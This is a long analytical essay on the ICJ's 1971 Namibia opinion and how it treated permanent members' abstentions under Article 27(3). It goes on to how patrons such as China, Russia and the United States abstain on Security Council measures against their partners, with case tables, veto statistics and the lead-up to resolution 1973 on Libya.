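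To answer the objection, the Secretary-General annexed to his statement a list of 105 resolutions on which a permanent member had voluntarily abstained, in whole or in part. Stavropoulos, who had published a shorter list in 1967, represented the Secretary-General at the hearings. The annex also sets out what would be in doubt if abstention blocked a resolution, including the 1958 observer mission to Lebanon, the 1968 resolution on protecting states that had given up nuclear weapons by treaty, and the standing of Liechtenstein and San Marino as parties to the Court's Statute.

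### The Court's answer, step by step

The Court disposed of the objection in paragraphs 20 to 22. It began by presuming that a resolution is valid if a properly constituted UN organ passes it under its rules of procedure and the organ's president declares it passed. A presumption puts the burden on the challenger but does not decide the case, and the Court went on to examine South Africa's objections because they concerned its own power to answer. The presumption helps less than it appears to, because the voting rule is in the Charter, not in the Council's rules of procedure, and South Africa disputed whether the vote had satisfied that rule.

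The International Court of Justice then turned to the Council's practice. It found from proceedings over a long period that presidential rulings and the positions of members, especially the permanent members, had "consistently and uniformly" treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption. It cited no ruling, resolution or date. "Uniformly" goes too far, since a Soviet delegate had told an Assembly committee the opposite in 1946 and some elected members had doubted the ruling on Israel in 1949. The word is reasonably accurate for what the permanent members did in the Council from 1947 onwards.

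The third step concerns the meaning of an abstention. A member that abstains, the Court wrote, "does not signify its objection to the approval of what is being proposed". A permanent member that wants to stop a resolution has only to vote against it. The Court's statement is doubtful as a description of governments' attitudes. The Soviet Union abstained on the resolution before the Court although it thought the request a bad idea and said so, and Britain abstained although it disliked the question. The statement makes better sense as a description of legal effect. A permanent member can block a resolution only by voting no, whatever it feels or says in its explanation of vote, so it could not turn an abstention into a veto by announcing that it meant one.

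In the same sentence, the judges described these resolutions as requiring the "unanimity of the permanent members", even though two of the five had abstained on the resolution under discussion. Unanimity here can only mean that none of the five votes against a resolution.

Fourth, the judges noted that the Council had continued the same practice after Article 27 was amended in 1965. They gave this only a subordinate clause, though Portugal and Gross had pressed the point hardest. The Secretary-General had counted 25 resolutions since the amendment on which a permanent member abstained, so the continuity was not in doubt. Gross worried mainly that a resolution could now pass without a yes vote from any permanent member. The Court did not discuss this, and did not need to, because China, France and the United States had all voted for resolution 284. Still, its wording fits the first of Gross's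 two versions of the rule, which requires nine votes and no negative vote from a permanent member. If only a permanent member's negative vote can block a resolution that has nine votes, abstentions by all five cannot block it.

The Court's final step was to say that UN members had "generally accepted" the procedure, so that it showed "a general practice of that Organization". The Court needed this wider acceptance because the Council's fifteen members cannot settle on their own what a treaty with more than 120 parties means. The word "generally" allows for a few objectors, and the Court's paragraph does not mention the protests by Portugal and South Africa. Britain and the Soviet Union, the two permanent members whose abstentions were at issue, did not help South Africa's case. Neither filed a written statement or spoke at the hearings, so neither told the judges that its abstention had blocked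 the request.

Paragraph 22 of the opinion covers only voluntary abstention, not a permanent member's absence, so it adds nothing to the old debate about the resolutions on Korea that the Council adopted in 1950 while the Soviet Union was absent.

### Namibia as a "situation"

South Africa also invoked the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain, arguing that the states that had asked the Council to take up Namibia were in a dispute with it. Five of these states, Burundi, Nepal, Sierra Leone, Syria and Zambia, had voted for resolution 276. Without them the resolution would have had eight votes, one too few. South Africa also complained that the Council had not invited it to take part in the discussion. Article 32 requires such an invitation when a state that is not on the Council is a party to a dispute under consideration.

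The Court answered both complaints in paragraphs 23 to 26. It said the two rules apply only after the Council has determined that the matter is a dispute. The duty to abstain also requires the Council to have found that particular members are parties to the dispute. The Council's agenda described Namibia as a "situation", and no member state had proposed treating it as anything else. South Africa had received due notice of the agenda item. The Court held that if South Africa thought there was a dispute, it should have told the Council then, and could not raise the point for the first time before the Court.

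The distinction between a "dispute" and a "situation" is the least convincing part of the Court's reasoning on the vote. Gros (1971), the French judge, attacked it in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Gros* when discussing South Africa's request to appoint a judge of its own for the case. The Court's rules allowed this if the opinion concerned a legal question pending between states, but the Court refused by ten votes to five. Gros replied that a dispute between states does not disappear because a political body puts a "situation" on its agenda. The Assembly had itself referred in 1960 to "the dispute which has arisen" between South Africa and other members, and the Court had found a conflict of legal views and interests between them in 1962.

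Gros was writing about the composition of the bench, but his argument works at least as well against paragraph 26. Article 27(3) does not require the Council to declare first that a dispute exists.

The Court's view has some merit. Somebody has to decide whether a dispute exists and who is party to it, and if states could reopen that question years after a vote, few of the Council's recommendations would be secure. South Africa also weakened its claim by not raising the objection in 1969 and 1970. A serious drawback is that the Council can avoid the duty to abstain by not labelling a matter a dispute. If a finding that a dispute exists counts as a substantive decision, a permanent member could even veto the finding that would oblige it to abstain. The test also raises another obstacle for Bhattacharjee's argument that Russia, as a patron, was a party to the war in Sudan, because the Council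 would have had to find this before the vote.

### What an abstaining member has to do

Article 25 commits UN members to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Before the judges could say what other states owed Namibia, they had to determine whether the Council had made any binding decisions or only recommendations. They addressed this in paragraphs 108 to 116, reading resolutions 264, 269 and 276 together as having a cumulative effect.

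The Court first had to identify the source of the Council's power, since resolution 276 does not impose sanctions or authorise force. It found the power in Article 24, which gives the Council its main responsibility for peace and security. It held that this general power extends beyond the specific powers listed in other chapters. It then reasoned that a declaration of illegality must have some effect. The Council had made the declaration on behalf of all the members, so the Court considered it untenable for them to be free to ignore it or recognise the results of the illegal conduct.

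The Court also rejected the argument that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII, for three reasons. The article refers to the Council's decisions without limiting them to any type. It comes directly after Article 24, among the provisions on the Council's general functions and powers, and not in Chapter VII. The best reason is the third, that Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered only Chapter VII measures, because Articles 48 and 49 already make those binding.

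Another argument was that the Council had only urged states to act, not ordered them to. The Court replied that whether a resolution is binding must be judged from its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that help show its legal effect. Lawyers still use this test. The Council had mentioned Article 25 in the preamble to resolution 269, and the Court concluded that both the declaration of illegality and the call to avoid dealings with South Africa over Namibia were binding on all UN members.

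Rosalyn Higgins, a British international lawyer who later became the Court's president, defended this approach in 1972. In her view, it matters whether the Council meant to decide or to recommend, not which chapter of the Charter it used.

In paragraph 116 the Court added that members must comply with such a decision even if they voted against it or were not on the Council. It did not mention members that abstained, but their duty to comply can hardly be weaker than that of members that voted no. Abstention is the important case for a permanent member, because it can be bound by a substantive resolution on which it abstained, whereas its negative vote would have defeated the resolution.

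France and Britain were in exactly that position. They had abstained on resolutions 264, 269 and 276, and the duties that the Court derived from those resolutions were quite specific:

- to recognise that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal, and to give it no support there;
- to make no treaties with South Africa in which it purported to act for Namibia, and to stop applying parts of existing two-state treaties that required active cooperation over the territory;
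- to send no diplomatic missions whose area included Namibia, and to withdraw any consular agents already there;
- to avoid economic dealings with South Africa over Namibia that might entrench its hold on the territory.

The Court made an exception for acts that other states could not ignore without harming the inhabitants, such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages.

The judges disagreed more about other states' duties than about South Africa's duty to leave. They voted 13 to 2 that South Africa must withdraw, with Fitzmaurice and Gros against, but only 11 to 4 on what other UN members had to do, because Onyeama and Petrén joined the dissenters. Fitzmaurice (1971), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, denied that the Council had any power to revoke a mandate. He wrote that it cannot make permanent changes in territorial rights, even when it is genuinely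 keeping the peace. If he was right, France and Britain had no duties under resolution 276, for reasons unrelated to how they voted.

The ruling limits what a permanent member can achieve by strategic abstention, which means knowingly letting a measure pass without supporting it. A member that abstains can avoid endorsing a binding measure against its partner, but it must obey the measure like every other UN member. For example, a government that abstains on a binding arms embargo and keeps delivering arms violates the Charter.

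Under the Court's test, whether a resolution is binding depends partly on its terms and the debate over it. A permanent member can therefore bargain for softer language and declare in the chamber that it considers the text non-binding, as the United States did in 2024 after abstaining on resolution 2728, on Gaza. Neither precaution is reliable. One member's statement is only part of the debate, and the Court found the paragraph of resolution 276 about dealings with South Africa binding even though it begins with "Calls upon all States".

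### The other judges and the abstention point

The judges who disagreed with the majority did so mainly over the mandate. None of the nine conclusions in Fitzmaurice's long dissent concerns abstention. The opening pages of Gros's dissent deal with the composition of the bench and the existence of a dispute. *Separate Opinion of Judge Onyeama* (Onyeama, 1971) lists four points of disagreement with the majority, none of them about abstention: the participation of a judge who had earlier worked on a Council resolution about Namibia, South Africa's request for a judge of its own, the Court's competence to review resolutions, and the effect of resolution 276. Zafrulla Khan declared that he agreed entirely with the opinion, twenty-two years after he had argued the opposite for Pakistan.

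One of Onyeama's four matters bears on the vote. The majority had said that the Court has no power of judicial review over UN organs, but that it would consider the objections because South Africa had raised them. Onyeama thought this too timid. He wrote that the Court had a duty to examine every relevant resolution, whether or not anyone objected, because judges cannot state the consequences of an act whose validity they have merely assumed. Dillard (1971), in *Separate opinion of Judge Dillard*, came to a similar view on more practical grounds. He argued that the opinion would have carried less weight if the majority had declined to examine the resolutions and a well-argued dissent had then cast doubt on them. He added that it is not in the UN's long-term interest to seem reluctant to have its resolutions tested legally.

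### How well the reasoning holds up

Paragraph 22 is thinly reasoned by Onyeama's standard. South Africa had devoted many pages to the Charter's wording, its other language versions, the San Francisco conference and the limits of subsequent practice, and the Court answered none of it directly. A reader cannot tell whether the judges thought the text was ambiguous, or clear but superseded by later practice. The best defence of this brevity is that the Secretary-General's annex in the case file listed the resolutions by date and subject, so anyone who doubted the finding on practice could check it. The brevity did little to weaken the rule on abstention, for which the evidence is overwhelming, but it made the opinion less useful as a guide to other disputes about the Charter, because the Court never explained how much practice is enough and whose practice counts.

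A more serious complaint is that the Court let the Security Council validate its own conduct. The Council's presidents ruled that an abstention was not a veto, the Council acted on those rulings, and the judges then cited both as proof that the Charter allows the practice. By that reasoning, any organ could expand its powers by exceeding them often enough. The presumption in paragraph 20 makes this worse because it relies on the president's own declaration that a resolution has passed.

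The reply is that the permanent members themselves built up the practice, which took away their power to block a decision by abstaining. South Africa's own statement acknowledges in a footnote that Spender accepted that a party's conduct could be evidence against that party, though not in its favour. A permanent member that has abstained for years on the understanding that its abstention does not block a decision is poorly placed to claim otherwise.

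This does not settle the complaint, because the practice disadvantaged more than the permanent members. States such as Portugal and South Africa also lost some protection, though they had not established the practice themselves. The Court needed its finding that the UN membership as a whole had accepted the procedure in order to apply it against them. That finding is sound for 1950 to 1965, and South Africa conceded the point for those years. Three protests by two governments that the Council was criticising at the time do not overturn it.

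Spender's remark about later members can also be used to argue that they accepted the practice. States that joined after 1950 could tell the Court little about what the founders intended in 1945, but they joined an organisation that openly counted votes in this way, and many entered through resolutions on which a permanent member had abstained. Their accession is better evidence of acceptance than an original member's silence would be.

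South Africa could also say that the opinion did not bind it. Fitzmaurice had made this point about the Court's 1950 opinion, and it is correct for 1971 too. But it has less force against the ruling on abstention than against the ruling on the mandate. South Africa denied any duty to leave Namibia both before and after the opinion, whereas the Council had applied its voting rule since the 1940s and would have continued to do so without the opinion. In October 1971, in resolution 301, the Council agreed with the Court's conclusions on Namibia, and France and Britain again abstained. A binding judgment on abstention was never likely anyway, because only states can be parties to the Court's contentious cases and the Council cannot be sued in one.

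### Interpretation or amendment

South Africa argued that the Council's practice was neither an interpretation of "concurring votes", because those words were unambiguous, nor a valid amendment, because it had bypassed the Charter's amendment procedure. The Court did not openly classify the practice as either. The opinion's wording weakly suggests interpretation, since the Court wrote that members had "interpreted" the practice of abstention as no bar to the adoption of resolutions and used the word "amendment" only for the formal change of 1965.

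The International Law Commission, the expert body that drafts international law for the General Assembly, treated the question more fully in its 2018 conclusions on subsequent practice. The Commission presumes that parties applying a treaty intend to interpret it, not amend it. It adds that states have not generally recognised that a treaty can be amended by practice, which is close to what South Africa argued in 1970. But the Commission also rejects the narrow view of practice on which South Africa relied. It considers practice that establishes the parties' agreement about a treaty's meaning to be one of the primary means of interpreting the treaty, not merely something to consult when the text is obscure. It also recognises that silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction.

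The Commission accepts that an organ's practice may contribute to the interpretation of a treaty that sets up an international organisation, and that it may also express an agreement among the member states. Its commentary presents the Namibia opinion as combining the Council's practice with the member states' general acceptance of it. This supplies the explanation that the judges left out. It also usefully narrows the precedent, since an organ that continues a practice over its members' objections cannot claim the same support.

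The Court has relied on practice in later cases too. In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, it considered Article 12 of the Charter, which bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. The Assembly had long ago stopped observing the bar strictly, and the Court held that this "accepted practice" was consistent with the article. In a 2009 judgment on navigation between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it went further and said that practice can lead to a departure from the parties' original intent if it rests on their tacit agreement. If that still counts as interpretation, there is no sharp line between interpretation and amendment.

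The members' practice is better described as interpreting Article 27(3) than as changing it, though it is a close call. The Spanish text almost rules out the reading they adopted, but the duty of parties to a dispute to abstain and the League's treatment of abstentions make it tenable.

Whether the practice interpreted the Charter or amended it matters for the earliest resolutions. If it was an interpretation, the Charter has had this meaning since 1945, which covers the first resolution on Spain in 1946 and the recommendation to admit Israel in 1949. An amendment by practice would have taken effect only once the practice became general, on a date nobody could identify, and the earliest resolutions would need some other justification.

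Allowing conduct alone to amend Article 27(3) would also endanger the duty of parties to a dispute to abstain, because a permanent member could argue that seventy years of neglect had repealed it. That argument is weaker if practice has effect only through the agreement of UN members, because states still protest when the duty is ignored, while they hardly ever protested against voluntary abstention.

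## The view that abstention is the workable route against a partner

Abstention lets a permanent member allow Council action against its partner without voting for it, whether the practice interprets the Charter or amends it. A yes vote would set the member against its partner, and a veto would make it publicly responsible for what the partner does next. Abstaining avoids both, and the sponsors get a resolution as binding as a unanimous one.

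The alternatives look worse for anyone who wants binding measures. The General Assembly can only recommend sanctions, the duty to abstain does not cover them, and the permanent members will not ratify an amendment that removes their own veto. That leaves persuading the patron to vote yes or to abstain, and abstention is the smaller request.

### Why a government chooses to abstain

Much of the research on strategic abstention is about China. Shichor (2007), in *China's Voting Behavior in the UN Security Council*, describes abstention as Beijing's way of sending a message without taking sides or alienating allies. In December 2000 the Council widened its sanctions on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. China abstained, and its delegate called sanctions a double-edged sword that could harm innocent people. In Shichor's view, Beijing did not want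 to offend the Taliban by voting yes or antagonise Washington by voting no.

A Chinese account is similar but more flattering. *China as A Permanent Member of the UN Security Council* (2014), a paper from a Shanghai foreign-policy institute, calls China's habit of abstaining "principled pragmatism", by which China signals discontent with part of a resolution but lets the Council keep working. The paper adds that China also knew its influence was limited and did not want to spend resources on managing distant crises.

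The principles are probably more than a pretext. *China and United Nations Security Council Sanctions*, a study of sanctions drafts from 1971 to 2016, found that China's public statements against sanctions had frequently shaped how it voted. Sponsors may therefore be able to meet a stated objection by changing the text. The political scientist Courtney Fung stresses status instead. In Perspectives@SMU's *Beijing's desire to align with both powerful peers and less influential states* (2019), she suggests that over Libya in 2011, when observers had expected a veto, China accepted some risk to its core interests for the sake of its standing.

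Russia's motives have changed more. In the early 1990s it needed Western money and goodwill and rarely blocked anything. More recently its diplomats have denied that a veto carries much shame. Security Council Report quotes a Russian delegate who told the Assembly in July 2022 that vetoes often result from a "tactical struggle" in which one side wants to make the other look bad. The complaint is self-serving but has some basis, because sponsors do sometimes force a vote on a doomed draft to put the veto on record. An abstention would then spoil their plan.

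Permanent members also have a longer-term reason to let each other's drafts through. The legal scholar Nico Krisch argued that the great powers gain from Council approval because it makes other states readier to accept their initiatives, and that each must compromise to avoid the others' vetoes. Cai, in *The UN Security Council*, objects that Krisch was writing in the early 2000s, when the five were still fairly united, and might have reconsidered a few years later. The objection seems fair, because a government has little reason to build goodwill with rivals it expects to oppose it anyway.

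### What makes a veto costly

Yun Sun, in a 2011 article for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, compared China's abstention on Libya with two earlier vetoes. China and Russia had vetoed sanctions drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had reservations about the Myanmar draft, and the African Union had reservations about the Zimbabwe draft. Over Libya, however, the Arab League, the African Union and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference had all condemned the government's conduct.

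The Shanghai paper says that China has often wanted regional bodies, not the Council, to handle countries such as Myanmar, North Korea and Zimbabwe. China loses that argument when the regional body itself asks the Council to act, which is partly why regional support matters to it. A veto would also offend the developing countries whose sovereignty China claims to defend.

China also has reason to avoid isolation within the Council. Sun notes that Russia voted with China on Myanmar and Zimbabwe, and that Russia's support for sanctions on Iran and North Korea had a major effect on China's calculations. The later record supports this. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 16 Chinese vetoes between 2000 and September 2025, all cast alongside a Russian no vote. The sponsor of a resolution against a partner that both countries protect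 should therefore seek Russia's abstention first. If Russia agrees to abstain, China is unlikely to veto alone, but China's abstention does not make a lone Russian veto unlikely.

A limited text also makes a veto harder to defend. If a draft imposes no penalties and repeats what the patron has already said in public, the patron has to explain why it blocked it. But the patron has more to lose by letting a text pass if it threatens the partner's income or hold on power.

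Since 2022 a veto has also led to a debate in the General Assembly, under resolution 76/262. Liechtenstein and other states drafted the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly's president must convene a meeting within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation. The resolution invites the Council to send a special report at least 72 hours before the meeting and gives the vetoing member precedence on the list of speakers. That member need not explain its veto, but every vetoing member had chosen to speak as of the end of 2025.

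France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the measure's 83 co-sponsors. Security Council Report offers plausible reasons for their support. The measure drew attention to Russia's vetoes, and France and the United Kingdom had not cast a veto since 1989. The United States mostly uses its veto on Israel and the Palestinians, which the General Assembly already debates regularly.

Vetoes have not become rarer since the debates began. Sievers and Daws count 58 vetoed draft resolutions from 2000 to September 2025, 17 of them after resolution 76/262. By our calculation, that is about five drafts a year since the resolution and fewer than two a year before it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, and we cannot know how many vetoes there would have been without the debates. Still, a government willing to veto a draft in front of the other fourteen Council members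 is unlikely to be deterred by a second meeting at which it speaks first.

None of these pressures is decisive. In February 2012 China and Russia vetoed a draft on Syria that supported an Arab League peace plan and had thirteen votes in favour. Yan (2012), in *China's Veto on Syria*, reports that many people expected the veto to damage China's image and offend both Arab and Western governments, consequences that China could foresee and accepted.

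### Five resolutions that passed

Resolutions like the five below are the usual evidence for this view. In each, a permanent member abstained on a measure directed at a state it protected to some degree. Votes are listed as in favour, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Vote | Patron and partner | Measure | Patron's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 820, 17 April 1993 | 13–0–2 | Russia; Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) | Tighter trade and financial sanctions unless the Bosnian Serbs accepted a peace plan | Peace talks needed more time |
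| 825, 11 May 1993 | 13–0–2 | China; North Korea | Call to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea should settle the matter with the nuclear inspectors, the United States and South Korea |
| 1559, 2 September 2004 | 9–0–6 | Russia; Syria | Call for foreign forces to leave Lebanon and for militias to disband | The text was one-sided and ignored the wider Middle East conflict |
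| 2334, 23 December 2016 | 14–0–1 | United States; Israel | Declaration that Israeli settlements in occupied territory have no legal validity, and a demand to stop building them | The text focused too narrowly on settlements, and the UN treats Israel unfairly |
| 2669, 21 December 2022 | 12–0–3 | China and Russia; Myanmar | Demand for an end to violence, and a call to free political prisoners | China preferred a statement to a resolution; Russia saw no threat to international peace |

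Only resolution 820 imposed sanctions, and Yugoslavia was probably the loosest partner of the five. Russia sympathized with the Serbs, and nationalists in its parliament pressed the government to defend them. But Russia had voted for the original trade sanctions in May 1992, and a UN arms embargo barred it from supplying weapons. President Yeltsin faced a referendum on 25 April 1993, and Moscow wanted the Council to wait until afterward. The Council voted earlier but set the new sanctions to take effect nine days later, the day after the referendum. Even so, in December 1994 Russia vetoed a draft meant to stop fuel and other supplies from reaching Serb-held areas through Yugoslavia.

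China and North Korea had a much closer formal tie, a 1961 defence treaty. Their relationship was at a low point in 1993 because China had recognised South Korea the year before. Resolution 825 called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and contained no specific threat. North Korea suspended the withdrawal a month later, after direct talks with the United States, which was roughly the procedure China had recommended.

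Syria had long bought Soviet arms and still owed Moscow a large debt in 2004, but the two governments were not as close as they became after 2011. China also abstained on resolution 1559 on the ground, Shichor reports, that it dealt with Lebanon's internal affairs. The text did not name Syria, though everyone knew it meant Syrian troops. It received nine votes, the minimum needed to pass. Syria's troops left in April 2005, after the murder of Lebanon's former prime minister Rafik Hariri had set off mass protests, and the resolution was only partly responsible for the withdrawal.

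Israel is the closest partner in the table. Three months before abstaining in the December 2016 vote, the United States had agreed to give it $38 billion in military aid over ten years. In February 2011 the same administration had vetoed a similar draft on settlements that all fourteen other members supported. Support in the Council was equally strong in 2016, so neither isolation nor wording explains the change from veto to abstention. Timing is the more likely explanation. When the 2016 vote took place, President Obama had four weeks left in office, his party had lost the election, and several years of peace talks had failed.

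Myanmar gives the view its best support, because China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the country in 2007 but abstained in 2022, allowing resolution 2669 to pass. They did so even though China had large investments in Myanmar and Russia was selling weapons to its army. By then the army had overthrown the elected government, and ASEAN had adopted its own peace plan, which the resolution endorsed. But the resolution imposed no arms embargo and did not lead to stronger measures. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that members tried for several months in 2025 to agree on a new resolution or a formal statement on Myanmar. Resistance from China and Russia largely prevented this, and the Council issued only one press statement.

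In the five cases, the only partner sanctioned was one whose patron had already voted to sanction it, while the closest partner received a declaration without penalties. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule, but they give little reason to expect a patron to abstain on severe measures against a state it values highly.

South Sudan is a better example of a binding measure against a state in which the abstaining member had real stakes. China had oil interests there. It also signed a $248 million loan agreement with the country early in 2018, according to *Is China Contributing to the United Nations' Mission?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. That July, China and Russia abstained on resolution 2428, which imposed an arms embargo and passed with the minimum nine votes.

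An earlier attempt to impose an arms embargo on South Sudan failed on 23 December 2016, the day the Council adopted the resolution on Israeli settlements. Seven members voted in favour and eight abstained, including China and Russia. Nobody vetoed the draft, but it fell two votes short of the nine it needed. Persuading a patron to abstain is not enough if too many elected members also abstain, as they may well do when the target's neighbours oppose the measure.

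### How often permanent members abstain

Permanent members abstain often enough that abstention is a normal part of the Council's work, but some do so far more than others. Security Council Report's *Non-Consensus Decision-Making in the Security Council* (2014) counts abstentions on adopted resolutions from 1990 to mid-December 2013. China had 58, Russia 40, the United States 10, France 7 and the United Kingdom none.

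China's abstentions came mostly in the early part of that period. The Shanghai paper counts 51 between 1991 and 2005, more than any other permanent member, and says China abstained substantially less after 2000. China cast only two vetoes in those fifteen years, on Guatemala in 1997 and Macedonia in 1999. It used both to punish countries for their relations with Taiwan, not to protect a partner. Anyone who studied China's votes up to 2005 could reasonably conclude that it would always abstain in the end.

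Shichor reached a similar conclusion. His figures ran to August 2006, and he thought China was very unlikely to veto sanctions on Iran, or even the use of force against it. He was right about the sanctions for many years. But his conclusion failed as a general forecast almost at once, since China vetoed a draft resolution on Myanmar in January 2007 and one on Zimbabwe in 2008.

The resolutions adopted without full support between 1990 and 2013 were also concentrated in a few conflicts. Of these, 24 concerned Iraq or its invasion of Kuwait, 19 concerned Bosnia, and 10 concerned Sudan, the next most frequent subject. Many renewed or adjusted existing Council measures, so one political decision to stop resisting could produce a long run of abstentions.

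Figures for the whole Council show that agreement grew after the Cold War and then declined. The table combines numbers from the two Security Council Report studies, and we calculated some of the counts from their percentages.

| Period | Resolutions adopted | Without all 15 votes in favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 37 | 9 | 24.3% |
| 2013 (to 15 December) | 43 | 3 | 7.0% |
| 2014–2023 | 589 | 95 | 16.1% |
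| 2024 | 46 | 16 | 34.8% |
| 2025 | 44 | 17 | 38.6% |

The right-hand column does not measure strategic abstention, because it includes resolutions on which only elected members withheld support and others on which the abstaining permanent member had no partner to protect. For instance, China and Russia abstained in September 2025 on a force to fight gangs in Haiti, which is not a partner of either. Britain and France abstained in February 2025 on an American text about Ukraine because it did not mention Ukraine's territorial integrity.

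The rising share also does not show that abstention is solving more problems. The number of adopted resolutions fell every year from 2021 to 2025, and the 44 adopted in 2025 were the fewest since 1991. Members now abstain on texts that they might once have negotiated until all fifteen agreed.

China has voted yes on sanctions far more often than it has abstained. CSIS finds that it supported 182 of 190 sanctions-related resolutions from 2000 to 2018, abstained on four and vetoed four. The figure for abstentions looks too low, because CSIS itself mentions two on South Sudan and Shichor lists several more on Sudan and one on the Taliban, but correcting it would not change the overall pattern.

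North Korea shows why those yes votes matter. In 1993 China abstained on a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It voted for sanctions after the first North Korean nuclear test in October 2006, and it supported six more sanctions resolutions between 2009 and 2017, including some of the harshest the Council had imposed in decades. China often softened the drafts first, and its enforcement had gaps, but the Council's strongest measures against its treaty ally passed with its vote. Abstention may be the easiest thing to ask of a patron, but a patron angry with its partner can go further and vote for sanctions.

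### The drafts that failed

Lists of successful abstentions give a biased picture because adopted resolutions are numbered and recorded, while vetoed drafts are easy to forget and drafts that nobody tabled leave almost no trace. To judge how well the route works, we would need to know how often sponsors tried it.

The total of 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025 is a starting point but a poor denominator, because it includes many cases that offer little evidence of whether a patron would abstain on action against a partner. Sievers and Daws attribute 318 vetoes to particular members: 155 to the Soviet Union or Russia, 94 to the United States, 30 to the United Kingdom, 21 to China and 18 to France. The other two were on candidates for Secretary-General and took place in private. Of the 318, 60 blocked applications for UN membership, most of them Soviet vetoes from the early Cold War. Others protected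 the permanent member itself, as Russia's vetoes on Ukraine do.

Of the 58 draft resolutions vetoed since 2000, the United States blocked 17 on Israel and the Palestinians, and Russia blocked 18 on Syria. These two partnerships account for 60 per cent of the total. Most others, such as those with Myanmar, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, account for only one vetoed draft each. This suggests that patrons protect a few partners repeatedly, and that their abstentions on other countries are a bad guide to how they will vote on those few.

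Since 2000 the United States has abstained on at least eight resolutions about Israel and the Palestinians, in 2000, 2002, 2004, 2009 and 2016, and three times over Gaza in 2023 and 2024. Set against the 17 vetoes, Washington let a text through roughly one time in three when it was unwilling to vote yes. But none of the eight resolutions imposed sanctions on Israel, and the rate would be lower if the drafts that sponsors dropped because they expected a veto could be counted. Isolation in the Council has done little to change American votes on Israel. Both drafts that the United States vetoed in 2025 had the support of all fourteen other members.

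Many of China's abstentions made no difference to the result. When Russia alone vetoes a draft, China often abstains. According to Security Council Report, it did so between 2016 and 2025 on subjects that included Syria, Yemen, Mali, North Korea and weapons in outer space. Kwon points out in *China Abstains Again on UN Security Council Resolution Opposing Russia's Annexation* that China also abstained in September 2022 on a draft against Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory, as it had over Crimea in 2014. China could look moderate without hurting its partner, since these drafts were going to fail anyway. These abstentions should not count as evidence that China will let a measure through when its own vote decides the outcome.

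Counting vetoed drafts can also make the route look worse than it is, because a veto is sometimes one step in a negotiation. On 10 July 2020 China and Russia vetoed a draft by Belgium and Germany to keep aid flowing into Syria, although it had thirteen votes in favour. The table of competing Council drafts kept by The Procedure of the UN Security Council shows that a revised text by the same sponsors passed the next day as resolution 2533, with twelve votes in favour and three abstentions, including those of China and Russia. The new version kept one border crossing open instead of two. In a tally of drafts, this single dispute counts as one failure and one success, although the sponsors got about half of what they wanted.

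The most serious gap is the drafts that never reached a vote. Diplomats call the threat that stops them a "pocket veto". According to Security Council Report, nobody has a reliable count because a written record exists only if sponsors circulate the draft as a Council document, which they usually do only when they expect it to pass. Governments may also disagree about whether anyone made a threat. The report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as places where an open or implied veto threat prevented meaningful action during atrocities.

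The missing drafts are unlikely to be a random sample. Sponsors give up most readily when the patron is strongly committed and the proposed measure is severe, which is when abstention would matter most. The visible record therefore overstates how often the route works against a well-protected partner, though no one can calculate by how much. It still supports the narrower claim that abstention has repeatedly let the Council criticise a partner, and has occasionally let it impose sanctions on one, when the patron's commitment was modest and the region did not object.

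## The view that Libya in 2011 closed the route

In March 2011 Russia and China abstained on resolution 1973 and so allowed other states to bomb Libya, a much more severe measure than criticism or sanctions. Within eight months Libya's government had fallen and its leader was dead. A common reading since then is that Russia and China regretted the abstention and resolved not to repeat it. If so, abstention was a workable route for Council action against a partner until Western governments misused it.

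### From sanctions to force in nineteen days

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, began in mid-February 2011, and his forces fired on the crowds. On 26 February the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1970 under Chapter VII. According to the United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011), the resolution referred the situation to the International Criminal Court, imposed an arms embargo, and applied travel bans and asset freezes to members of Gaddafi's family and other listed people. Nobody in the chamber spoke for Gaddafi. Libya's representative had broken with him and welcomed the resolution as a signal that the "fascist regime" must end. China's delegate said he had supported the text because of Libya's special circumstances, a way of denying that it set a precedent.

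As the attacks continued, the Arab League called on 12 March for a no-fly zone against Libyan military aircraft and for safe areas in places under shelling. By 17 March Gaddafi's troops were closing in on Benghazi, the main rebel city, and the French foreign minister told the Council that it might have only hours to act. The Council adopted resolution 1973 that evening by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 1973 (2011)*, 2011).

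The draft received one vote more than it needed. Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa all voted for it, and if two of them had abstained, it would have failed without a veto.

The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011) gives the full text. Its main provisions went well beyond the Arab League's request:

- States could take "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for military force, to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack.
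- All flights over Libya were banned, apart from humanitarian and a few other authorised ones, and states could use force to uphold the ban.
- States could stop and inspect ships on the high seas that they suspected of breaking the arms embargo.
- The asset freeze now covered the central bank and the national oil company.
- A panel of up to eight experts would monitor the sanctions.

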